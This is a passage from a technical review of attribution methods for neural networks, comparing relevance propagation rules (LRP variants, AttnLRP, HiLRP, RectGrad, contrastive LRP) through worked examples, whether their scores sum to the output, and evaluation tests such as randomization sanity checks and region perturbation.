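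So a single unit conserves its output, but a deep network does so only if the relevance blocked at inactive units adds up to zero. The example also shows how strongly the scores depend on the data. At (2, 1), h₁ contributes 4 to the output but receives no relevance, because it did not vary during training. The same problem affects the microphones. If the hum tends to rise with the voice, with a covariance half the variance of the voice, the pattern becomes (1.5, 0.5) and the scores become 3 and −1. Neither the model nor the input has changed. Sixt and colleagues make this dependence explicit by writing the linear pattern in terms of the covariance matrix C of the unit's inputs:

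a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

The multiplication by C pulls the patterns of all units towards the directions in which the data vary most.

Kindermans and colleagues tested their patterns on VGG-16, using half of the ImageNet training images to estimate them. They first measured how much information about each unit's output was left after subtracting the estimated signal. In the higher layers, the direction of the weights removed little more information than a random direction, while the patterns removed much more. They then replaced small patches of each image with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches. The network's confidence fell fastest with the ReLU pattern a₊. The simpler pattern a, estimated from all inputs, had clearly outperformed the weights in the first test, but in the second it outperformed only a random order, so better estimates of the signal at individual units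 do not guarantee a better heatmap.

### Whether a distractor should score zero

The second microphone is a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the target but helps a model remove noise from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that depends statistically on the target, so a suppressor should score zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for popular methods on a linear problem with two features. Several give the suppressor a nonzero score when the features are correlated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) includes gradient methods, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition among the affected methods, and states that for a linear model their scores reduce to the weights. This is imprecise for LRP-0, which gives (5, −3)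 here rather than the weights (1, −1), but the suppressor's score is nonzero either way.

PatternAttribution estimates one pattern for each unit and uses it for every input. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, instead approximate the model near a single input with a linear model and convert the linear model's weights into a pattern. They report fewer false positives than other methods on a benchmark of nonlinear tasks.

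A nonzero score for a suppressor is a false positive only if importance means dependence on the target. The model uses the second microphone, since setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 2 to 5. The score of −3 correctly describes this effect, and an engineer would need it to know whether a fault in the second microphone could change the output. The score of 0 is also correct, but it describes where the voice is recorded.

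### RectGrad: discarding small signals

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues also attribute noise to irrelevant features, but they remove it with a threshold. They trained a network on small photographs after replacing the upper left corner of each with random pixels. The gradient was nonzero in that corner, although the pixels there could not help with classification.

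Their method, RectGrad, lets a backward signal R through a unit with activation a only if

a · R > τ

This product is the unit's relevance under LRP-0 if R is the ordinary gradient. After the lowest layer, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the input and sets negative scores to zero. With τ = 0, the result is guided backpropagation times the input, with the negative values removed. Kim and colleagues set τ to a percentile of the products in each layer. They used the 98th percentile in their image comparisons, so only about the top 2% of units pass on any signal.

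RectGrad does not reassign what it discards. Kim and colleagues explain their choice of rule with the function a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ at (3, 2, 1, 0), where the four terms contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0, for a total of −77. If only one unit may pass, RectGrad keeps the 20, because the aim is to find what supports a class, so the remaining score is positive although the total is negative.

The percentile also determines how much of the image the map highlights. For photographs of a butterfly, maps between the 80th and 90th percentiles included the insect and nearby flowers or grass, while those above the 95th showed mainly the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues also retrained the network after removing pixels from the training images. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.539 for RectGrad and 0.541 for gradient times input, where lower is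 better. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels, the corresponding loss was 0.338 for RectGrad and 0.393 for DeepLIFT, the next best method. RectGrad was therefore much better at identifying the pixels that mattered least to the network's accuracy than those that mattered most.

*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) proposes leaving out the final multiplication by the input. Preprocessing often centres pixel values around zero, so this multiplication suppresses the scores of mid-tone pixels, such as those of a grey owl. Leaving it out would also change the units of the scores.

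### Contrasting a class with its alternatives

Excitation Backprop sometimes highlights objects that do not belong to the class. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for the elephant also included the zebra. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues add a second output unit with the opposite weights, which stands for "not an elephant", and subtract its map from the first. In the example network, the opposite unit has weights of −2, 1 and −1. At (2, 1), the random walk from this unit goes to h₂ and then to x₁.

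| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Opposite output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Difference without negative values | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When both maps sum to 1, their difference sums to zero whatever the network's output is. Zhang and colleagues then set negative values to zero. The sum of the remaining values measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. In this example, the subtraction also corrects the order of the features, because the opposite unit reintroduces h₂, which the z⁺ rule ignores.

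Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, apply the same idea to LRP. Using mainly the z⁺ rule, they found that LRP gave almost identical maps for an image's three most likely classes. Their contrastive LRP computes one map for the class and another for its opposite, which is either a unit with reversed weights or all the other classes together. Both passes start from the score S of the class being explained, and LRP conserves S in each. Gu and colleagues can therefore subtract one map from the other without rescaling, and the subtraction cancels the total S that the maps share. Dividing each map by its maximum instead would let a single noisy pixel determine the scale.

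Sixt and colleagues describe a slightly different version, in which the second pass starts from the actual scores of the other classes and the method divides each map by its sum. The difference between the two maps again sums to zero before the method removes the negative values.

To test the maps, Gu and colleagues covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around the highest score in each of 50,000 images and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell. On AlexNet, an older image classifier, the average drop was 0.16 with LRP and 0.20 to 0.21 with the contrastive versions. On VGG-16 the difference was smaller, with a drop of 0.37 for LRP and 0.38 to 0.39 for the contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation did better there, with 0.45, although it uses neither conservation nor contrast. The test covers only one location per image, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the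 map. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) question whether maps for different classes need to differ so much. A classifier processes the image in the same way for every class until the last layer, so similar maps may reflect how the network works. They consider the demand for contrast somewhat overstated for networks trained to name one object per image, but reasonable for those trained to name several. However, shared processing cannot explain why one class scored higher than another, which a contrastive map is meant to show.

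However, the values in a contrastive map are not shares of the output. In the example network, contrastive LRP with reversed weights subtracts (3, 0) from (2, 1) and sets the negative result to zero, which leaves scores of 0 and 1. The input x₁ scores 0 because it receives at least as much relevance for the opposite output as for the original one, even though setting x₁ to zero would lower the output from 3 to 1. Users who want a contrast with a meaningful total can apply a complete method to the difference between two class scores. If the zebra score is 5 above its baseline value and the elephant score is 3 above, the attributions sum to 2, which is how much the zebra score rose relative to the elephant score.

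## Relevance propagation in transformers: conservation against localization

The rules described so far suit layers that compute weighted sums and pass them through a ReLU. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, also contain attention and normalization. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and represents each token by a vector. An attention layer multiplies each vector by learned weights to obtain a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query and another's key is a logit, which measures how well the two match. The softmax function turns the logits zᵢ into positive attention weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the average of the values vᵢ under these weights:

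Aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)
O = Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ

LayerNorm, a common normalization, subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output.

### Why the scores cancel at a normalization

Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 on ReLU networks, loses its total at a normalization. Suppose the output of a function h stays the same when one multiplies all its inputs by the same positive number c:

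h(cx) = h(x)

The right side does not depend on c, so the derivative of the left side with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, the chain rule turns this into

Σᵢ xᵢ ∂h/∂xᵢ = 0

Gradient times input scores each feature by multiplying its value by the output's derivative with respect to it. If scaling all the inputs by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged, these scores sum to zero whatever the output is. For example, h = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) equals 0.6 at (3, 4). Its derivatives there are 0.128 and −0.096, so the scores are 0.384 and −0.384.

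The same argument applies to functions with f(cx) = cᵏf(x), for which the gradient-times-input scores sum to k · f(x). A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, so its scores sum to the output. A product of two inputs has k = 2, so the total doubles wherever a transformer multiplies a query by a key or an attention weight by a value.

LayerNorm's output depends slightly on the scale of its input, because the layer adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that a fraction ε/(ε + Var) of the relevance remains after propagation through the layer, where Var is the variance of the layer's input. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, that fraction is about 1 in 100,000.

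Skip connections carry some relevance around the normalizations, so the scores for a whole transformer need not sum to zero, but their sum can still be very different from the model's output. Ali and colleagues compared the two for many inputs. On a transformer that classifies handwritten digits, they were almost anticorrelated.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

Attention changes the total for a different reason. A token affects the output through its value, which enters the average, and also through its key, which helps to set the weights. Gradient times input counts both effects. Ali and colleagues calculate the resulting surplus for the case where the logits q and the token vectors x both average zero under the attention weights:

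2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂yⱼ

Here yⱼ is the layer's output for token j, and Covⱼ is the covariance under the weights for that token. The logits usually vary with the token vectors because the network computes them from those vectors, so the surplus is rarely zero. The surplus can be positive or negative, so an attention layer can receive too much or too little relevance.

They solve this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in LayerNorm as constants during the backward pass. Both layers then compute weighted sums, so LRP-0 applies. In the normalization example, the divisor √(3² + 4²) = 5 becomes a constant, so the scores are 0.6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which sum to the output. In software, users mark these quantities as constants and then run gradient times input.

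With this change, the sums followed the outputs much more closely. Ali and colleagues think biases in the linear layers explain the remaining deviations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that this early version also lacked an LRP rule for the activation functions between attention layers. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for these. At an input of 1, GELU's output is 0.84 and its slope is 1.08, so gradient times input passes on 1.08/0.84, or 129%, of the relevance. Later versions pass on exactly 100%.

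Ali and colleagues also tested whether the scores rank words correctly. They replaced every word of a film review with a placeholder, restored the words from the highest score to the lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On the SST-2 reviews, the area was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with fixed attention weights, 0.907 with fixed normalization and 0.908 with both. On the longer IMDB reviews, fixing only the attention weights lowered the area from 0.920 to 0.911, while fixing both raised it to 0.939. So most of the improvement came from fixing the normalization in LayerNorm, where the loss of relevance was worst.

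### AttnLRP: sending relevance through the softmax

When attention weights are treated as constants, queries and keys receive no relevance, so the scores cannot show why the network attended to one token rather than another. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore propagates relevance through the attention weights as well.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the steps. If the output O has relevance R, each product Aᵢvᵢ receives its proportional share, and the rule splits that share equally between the weight and the value:

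R(Aᵢ) = R(vᵢ) = Aᵢvᵢ / (2O) · R

The 2 cancels the doubling that gradient times input causes at a product. The softmax then passes the relevance of the weights to the logits:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σₖ R(Aₖ))

This second rule is gradient times input applied to the softmax. A final step splits each logit's relevance equally between the query and the key.

A layer with two tokens shows what happens to the total. The logits are 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 4 and 0, so the output is 3. The table shows only the first token's scores because the second token scores zero under every method listed.

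| Method | Value | Logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0.82 | 3.82 |
| Fixed attention weights | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.91 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

If the first logit were 0, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 2, so the match between query and key raises the output by 1. The fixed-attention rule conserves the total but gives this effect a score of zero. AttnLRP assigns it some relevance but loses 1.09 of the output in the softmax. The Shapley value conserves the total and also credits the match, but computing it for a whole transformer would be far too slow.

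Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss of relevance at the softmax. A softmax over N logits outputs 1/N for each even when all the logits are zero, which they compare to a bias. They argue that part of the softmax's output therefore belongs to no input, and they report that most rules that force it to conserve relevance can become numerically unstable. For functions that output zero when their inputs are zero, such as matrix products, they prefer rules without a bias term.

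Their claims about conservation depend on how one counts this bias. They value conservation because it relates the scale of each score to the output, and they concede that a bias that absorbs relevance technically violates it. But they follow Bach et al. in treating the bias as an extra unit, and so regard its share as "preserved, rather than lost". This accounting is consistent, but the input scores still sum to f(x) minus the absorbed relevance, so it doesn't help someone reading those scores. You et al. also describe the softmax rule as conserving relevance locally, which is true only if one counts the hidden bias.

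AttnLRP's scores also depend on details that do not affect the output. Adding 1 to both logits in the example leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the logits' scores change from 0.41 and 0 to 0.79 and −0.38. The rule for products has a similar problem, which You et al. illustrate with 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. Equal splitting gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. Both sets of scores add up to 24, as do the Shapley values for a zero baseline, which are 8 for each number.

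To see whether this matters in a trained network, You et al. used attention without the softmax, which allows queries, keys and values to be multiplied in either order. Two networks with the same weights but different multiplication orders classified small images of digits identically, yet their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

### HiLRP: maps that locate the object but sum to zero

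AttnLRP has no rules for some of the layers in hierarchical vision transformers, which process an image in stages and merge neighbouring patches along the way. In September 2026, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues proposed *HiLRP* (2026) to cover them. They reduce the attention and downsampling layers of these networks to four kinds of operation:

- Weighted sums use the γ-rule, with γ = 0.25 in most layers.
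- Products of two activations treat one factor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do with attention weights.
- Normalizations and gates treat the divisor or the gate as a constant.
- Rearrangements, such as dividing an image into windows, move the relevance along with the activations.

If every step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of steps, so a new architecture made of these operations needs no new derivation. Merging four patches, for instance, joins their vectors end to end and takes weighted sums of the result. Nishankar and colleagues also added a check that stops the program if a normalization runs without its rule, because omitting the rule even once can set the total to zero without raising an error.

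In an ablation, Nishankar and colleagues compared the two ways of handling the softmax. AttnLRP's rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, and the fixed-attention rule kept 0.82. AttnLRP's rule located objects better on ViT-B, a standard transformer without stages, which they attribute to double counting of attention from the class token, an extra token from which the network computes its prediction. They chose the fixed-attention rule for HiLRP despite its lower localization score.

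They then applied AttnLRP to five hierarchical networks without adding rules for the new layers, so those layers used ordinary gradients. The Pointing Game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the labelled object. The table gives the Pointing Game score for 100 images and the sum of the pixel scores as a fraction of the output.

| Network | AttnLRP, Pointing Game | AttnLRP, sum | HiLRP, Pointing Game | HiLRP, sum |
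|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The extended AttnLRP maps mostly point to the object, even though the scores sum to zero in four of them and to three times the output in the fifth. The Pointing Game uses only the position of the largest score, and scores that cancel, such as 0.384 and −0.384, still have a largest one. A user who checked only localization would not notice that the scores no longer add up to the output.

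HiLRP's totals are better than 0.00 or 3.08 but still far from 1. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the output never reaches the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues call the method conservation-valid on all five networks because its totals are neither zero nor inflated, which is a much weaker condition than conservation. Their exact result applies to token vectors in a high-precision reference implementation. They attribute the loss at the pixels to the γ-rule in the first layers. They report that between one sixth and four fifths of the output reaches the pixels, but their lowest value, 0.13, is closer to one eighth.

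The table also suggests that the trade-off doesn't always hold. HiLRP localized better on four of the five networks, and on Swin-B it was behind by only two images in a hundred. Among the networks without stages, AttnLRP scored higher on ViT-B (0.78 against 0.70), but HiLRP scored higher on the closely related DeiT-B (0.90 against 0.84). The methods differ in several rules, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the softmax.

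To get a reference that does not depend on labelled objects, Nishankar and colleagues estimated Shapley values for segments of 50 images by adding the segments in 64 random orders. The table shows the rank correlation of three methods with these estimates. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, weights a network's late feature maps by their gradients.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
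| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |

The uncertainty is about 0.06 either way, and Nishankar and colleagues treat only the gap on EfficientViT-B2 as a real difference between HiLRP and Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients agrees less well with the Shapley values on all three networks, even though it is complete. A rank correlation does not depend on the total, since multiplying all the scores by 0.13 would leave the correlation unchanged. The comparison does not include AttnLRP, so it provides no evidence that restoring part of the total brought the scores closer to the Shapley values.

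Nishankar and colleagues obtained all these results by testing their own method, and they state several limits. The objects in their images are large and central, so a blob in the middle that is the same for every image beats every method on two other localization measures. HiLRP does not fully cover MobileViT-v2, which normalizes over the whole image. The choice of γ affects localization on every network, and on EfficientViT-B2 it also affects the total, which rises sharply as γ approaches zero.

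They are less cautious about Faithfulness Correlation, a common test of whether masking high-scoring regions lowers the output. They dismiss it as noise because its averages, from −0.072 to 0.085, are small compared with the spread of 0.23 between single images. But an average over 100 images, the size of their main benchmark, has a standard error of about 0.023, so the largest averages may reflect real differences.

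### Language models and the relevance of position

In language models too, the better rule depends on the test. You et al. compared both rules with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much masking a single word changes the output. They used BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews. On short reviews from SST, the fixed-attention rule's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

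You et al. also removed words in order of relevance and measured how well each method separated important words from unimportant ones. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79), and the fixed-attention rule did better on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36). Replacing AttnLRP's softmax rule layer by layer improved agreement with leave-one-out most in the middle and later layers.

Leave-one-out scores have no fixed total either. In the product 2 · 3 · 4, setting any one number to zero lowers the output from 24 to 0, so the three scores sum to 72. A method that agrees with leave-one-out therefore captures the effect of removing single words, but its scores may not divide up the output correctly.

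Some applications do add up the scores. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP to compare the total relevance of image or audio tokens with that of text tokens. They found that text dominates and the imbalance tends to be greater when the model answers incorrectly. The softmax and the biases absorb relevance, so these totals are shares of the relevance that reaches the tokens, not of the whole output.

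Allouche and Keshet then adjust the keys and values while the model generates text, so that relevance moves towards the image or audio. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, this raised accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9% on questions about whether an object is present. This shows that the scores are useful as a control signal, but their usefulness here doesn't depend on conservation. The adjustment uses only differences between token scores, so adding the same amount to every score would not affect it.

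The fixed-attention rule has a more specific weakness with word order. Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers must encode each token's position separately. Some add a position vector to the token's vector at the input. If the word contributes 3 to one component of the sum and the position contributes 1, a relevance of 8 for that component is split in proportion, and the position's share is 2. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that omitting the position's share breaks conservation. Ali and colleagues avoided this loss by scoring the combined vector, but their scores don't separate the word from its position.

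Other models, including the LLaMA family, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Position then acts only through the attention weights, so a rule that holds those weights fixed gives position no relevance. Bakish and colleagues instead start from AttnLRP and assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. They collect this positional relevance separately in every layer and add it to the word's own score.

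On a version of LLaMA 2-7B trained to classify IMDB reviews, the same kind of word-restoring test that Ali and colleagues used gave an area under the curve of 0.779 for AttnLRP, 0.771 for positional relevance alone and 0.796 for the two combined. In the smallest of three image transformers, the overlap between the map and the labelled object rose from 52.9% to 55.9%.

These gains are not clear evidence for conservation, although Bakish and colleagues use it to motivate their method and state that their rules for rotary encoding satisfy it. Their last step discards all negative relevance before summing relevance across layers, so the final scores no longer add up to the output. When they removed this way of combining the layers, the area fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779.

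## What tests and theorems say about scores with and without a fixed sum

The sum of a set of scores is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the individual scores describe the model. Researchers have tested this by changing the model to see whether the scores change too, and by changing the input to see whether the scores predict how the output changes.

### Randomizing the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed what they called a sanity check. It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the heatmap after each step. The randomized network no longer makes the same predictions, so a heatmap that stays the same can't explain the original predictions. The test compares heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images are and equals 1 when they are identical.

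According to Sixt and colleagues, the original study reported that only guided backpropagation failed. They found a bug in the study's code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even after early layers were randomized, but the method also failed in their own run. They then applied the check to DeconvNet, RectGrad, Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT and several versions of LRP. Of these, only DeepLIFT and LRP-0 passed.

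### Why the maps become the same for every class

The z⁺ rule fails this check even though it conserves the total. Sixt and colleagues explain the failure by writing each layer's backward step as a matrix of shares. The entry in row i and column j is the share of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i below. No share is negative, and each column sums to 1 if biases receive nothing. A full backward pass multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

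R_input = Z₁Z₂ … Zₙ r

where r is the relevance at the output units.

Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second unit sends 40% of its relevance to the first unit below and 60% to the second. Classes A and B both have an output of 10, but A's relevance starts at the first unit and B's at the second. The last column shows cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

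| Layers passed | Map for A | Map for B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00, 3.00 | 4.00, 6.00 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 6.10, 3.90 | 5.20, 4.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 5.83, 4.17 | 5.56, 4.44 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 5.72, 4.28 | 5.70, 4.30 | 0.99999 |

Every map sums to 10, but after five layers the two classes have nearly the same map. Each layer averages the patterns from the layers below it, which brings them closer together. In this example, each layer shrinks the gap to 30% of its previous size.

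Sixt and colleagues prove that such a product approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of a single vector c. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit. It excludes limits with a column of zeros and limits with two orthogonal columns, where two units would send their relevance to entirely different places. Any relevance at the top then produces a multiple of c. Since the z⁺ rule's columns sum to 1, the multiplier is the total relevance, so the map approaches f(x) · c. The upper layers can change the map's scale through f(x), but not its pattern. If randomizing the last layer makes f(x) negative, the whole map changes sign. Sixt and colleagues observed such reversals, so they also compared each map with an inverted copy.

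A real network has a limited number of layers, so the theorem describes only a tendency. The accompanying simulations suggest that convergence is exponentially fast. It is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, because units mix only where their filters overlap, and distant units share no inputs. With filters one pixel wide, the patterns converge separately at each position.

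To measure the convergence, Sixt and colleagues kept the trained weights and started the backward pass from random relevance vectors, using five for each of 200 validation images. They then computed the cosine similarity between the propagated vectors at every layer. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for almost every method. The exceptions were LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, and the αβ-rule with α = 5 and β = 4 also converged less strongly on VGG-16. On a network with only six layers, the median similarity for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999.

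They also compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. With the z⁺ rule, the maps for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel in the same photograph were almost indistinguishable.

Whether a method converges depends on how it treats negative shares. LRP-0 keeps them, and on ReLU networks it equals gradient times input, which doesn't converge. DeepLIFT separates positive from negative contributions but lets them influence each other in the linear layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. For PatternAttribution, they have measurements on one set of patterns but no proof.

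Whether a method has a target sum doesn't predict whether it passes:

| Method | Target for the sum | Pattern depends on the upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | f(x) − f(x′) | yes |
| LRP-0 | f(x) | yes |
| z⁺ rule | f(x) | hardly |
| Gradient | none | yes |
| DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | none | hardly |

Practitioners can object that they rarely use the z⁺ rule throughout a network, so Sixt and colleagues also tested composite rules, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomization mainly changed how strongly the maps highlighted each area and left their finer structure the same. The convergence began where the αβ-rule took over. On ResNet-50, the composite rule didn't prevent global convergence. This network averages over all positions before its only fully connected layer, so the backward pass sends the same signal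 to every position. The composite rules tested did not include the γ-rule, which keeps part of the negative contributions, so the results don't establish how well the composite rules now recommended for image classifiers perform.

Contrastive methods make the maps more sensitive to the class but don't stop the convergence. In the limit, contrastive LRP would subtract f(x) · c from itself, leaving zero. In practice, it shows the small difference that remains before the two maps fully converge.

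### Objections to the randomization test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to introduce LRP, argue against using the test to rank methods. They summarize earlier criticism, including the finding that Integrated Gradients passes the test with signed scores but fails with their absolute values. Others had found that the same method can pass or fail depending on the task and the network.

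Their own first objection concerns the measure. For each patch of two maps A and B, the SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignores the model and returns random pixels therefore gets an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the model.

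Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the top layers of a network are randomized, because this changes only how the network uses the features that the lower layers extract. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, its score should be zero before and after. The team kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps. Plain areas such as a lake surface and grass had little relevance in both the original and randomized networks. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry the signal past a randomized layer, so the scores of the 1,000 classes before and after randomization remained clearly correlated, and a map that stayed similar would be correct.

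These objections weaken the randomization test more than they weaken the explanation by Sixt and colleagues. Their cosine measurements don't alter the network, so a change in the model cannot explain them, and noise would lower the similarity rather than raise it. Pixels that the lower layers don't respond to should score zero for every class, but this doesn't explain why the pixels those layers do respond to should have the same relative scores for every class.

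Binder and colleagues also replaced parts of images with blurred copies, and found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants predicted the effect on the classifier much better than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. This result and that of the randomization test can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Most ImageNet photographs show objects of a single class, as Sixt and colleagues point out, so a map that highlights the same conspicuous object for every class will usually highlight the right one.

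### Removing the highest-scoring regions

The blurring experiment is a variant of region perturbation, which Samek and colleagues introduced in their 2016 comparison of LRP, DeconvNet and gradient maps. The test divides the image into small squares, orders them by score, and destroys them one after another, starting with the highest. The faster the output falls, the better the map has identified what the network uses. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k steps, the result is the area over the perturbation curve:

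AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ⟩

where k runs from 0 to L and the brackets denote the average over all images.

In the example network at (2, 1), suppose that removing a feature means setting it to zero. If x₂ is removed first, the output falls from 3 to 0 and stays there, so the average drop is (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2. If x₁ is removed first, the output falls to 1 and then to 0, so the average drop is (0 + 2 + 3)/3 = 1.67. LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients rank x₂ first and get the larger average drop, while the z⁺ rule ranks x₁ first.

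Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two sets of photographs of places. They filled squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values and repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. 100 steps replaced 15.7% of the image. LRP had the largest area on all three collections, followed by DeconvNet. The gradient maps came last and did worse than a random order on one of the collections of places. The network had been trained on the other collection of places, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are unreliable on unfamiliar photographs.

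Of the two weaker methods, DeconvNet beat the gradient with squares 9 or 19 pixels wide, but not with squares 1, 3 or 5 pixels wide. Samek and colleagues link this to the network's filters, which are up to 11 pixels wide. DeconvNet projects whole filters into the image, so its scores suit regions of about that size.

The results for the ε-rule bear on conservation because a larger stabilizer ε absorbs more relevance. With squares of 9 pixels, ε = 100 did much better than ε = 0.01. In the comparison across region sizes, ε = 1 did better than much larger or smaller values, so the best ranking came from a rule that lost some, but not too much, of the total relevance.

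Random squares also create images unlike any the network has seen, so the output may fall for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Hooker and colleagues instead retrain the network on the altered images. Sixt and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random order in that test. The choice of removal procedure can therefore change which methods look good.

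### Why a ranking cannot test magnitude

Region perturbation uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them, or squaring them when they are all positive, doesn't change the result. In the example network, DeconvNet's scores of 3 and 9 sum to four times the output, but region perturbation gives them the same result, 2, as the complete scores from Integrated Gradients. The Pointing Game uses only the position of the highest score, which is why it could favour transformer maps whose scores sum to zero.

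The same limit applies to recent tests on language models. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) propagate the target word's output-layer vector back to the input while holding the recorded activations fixed. Their method could be complete, but they give up completeness by handling the softmax in a way that produces a more robust gradient. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by removing the highest-scoring tokens and, separately, by keeping only those tokens. The table shows the difference in the probability of the correct next token between the two cases, combined over different numbers of tokens, for factual sentences, reading comprehension and film reviews. Higher values are better.

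| Method | Facts | Reading | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

Integrated Gradients scores lower than Layer-wise Target Propagation on all three tasks. It also scores lower than mean attention, which averages the attention weights on each token, and those weights sum to 1 whatever the output is. Completeness is therefore unnecessary for finding the important tokens, but the table doesn't show whether any method measures how important they are.

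### Sensitivity-n: sums for every set of features

Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called sensitivity-n, which concerns the size of scores. A method satisfies it if the scores of any n features add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. When n = 1, each score must equal the drop from setting that feature alone to zero. When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness with a zero baseline.

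The next table applies this to the example network at (2, 1). DeconvNet starts from the output of 3.

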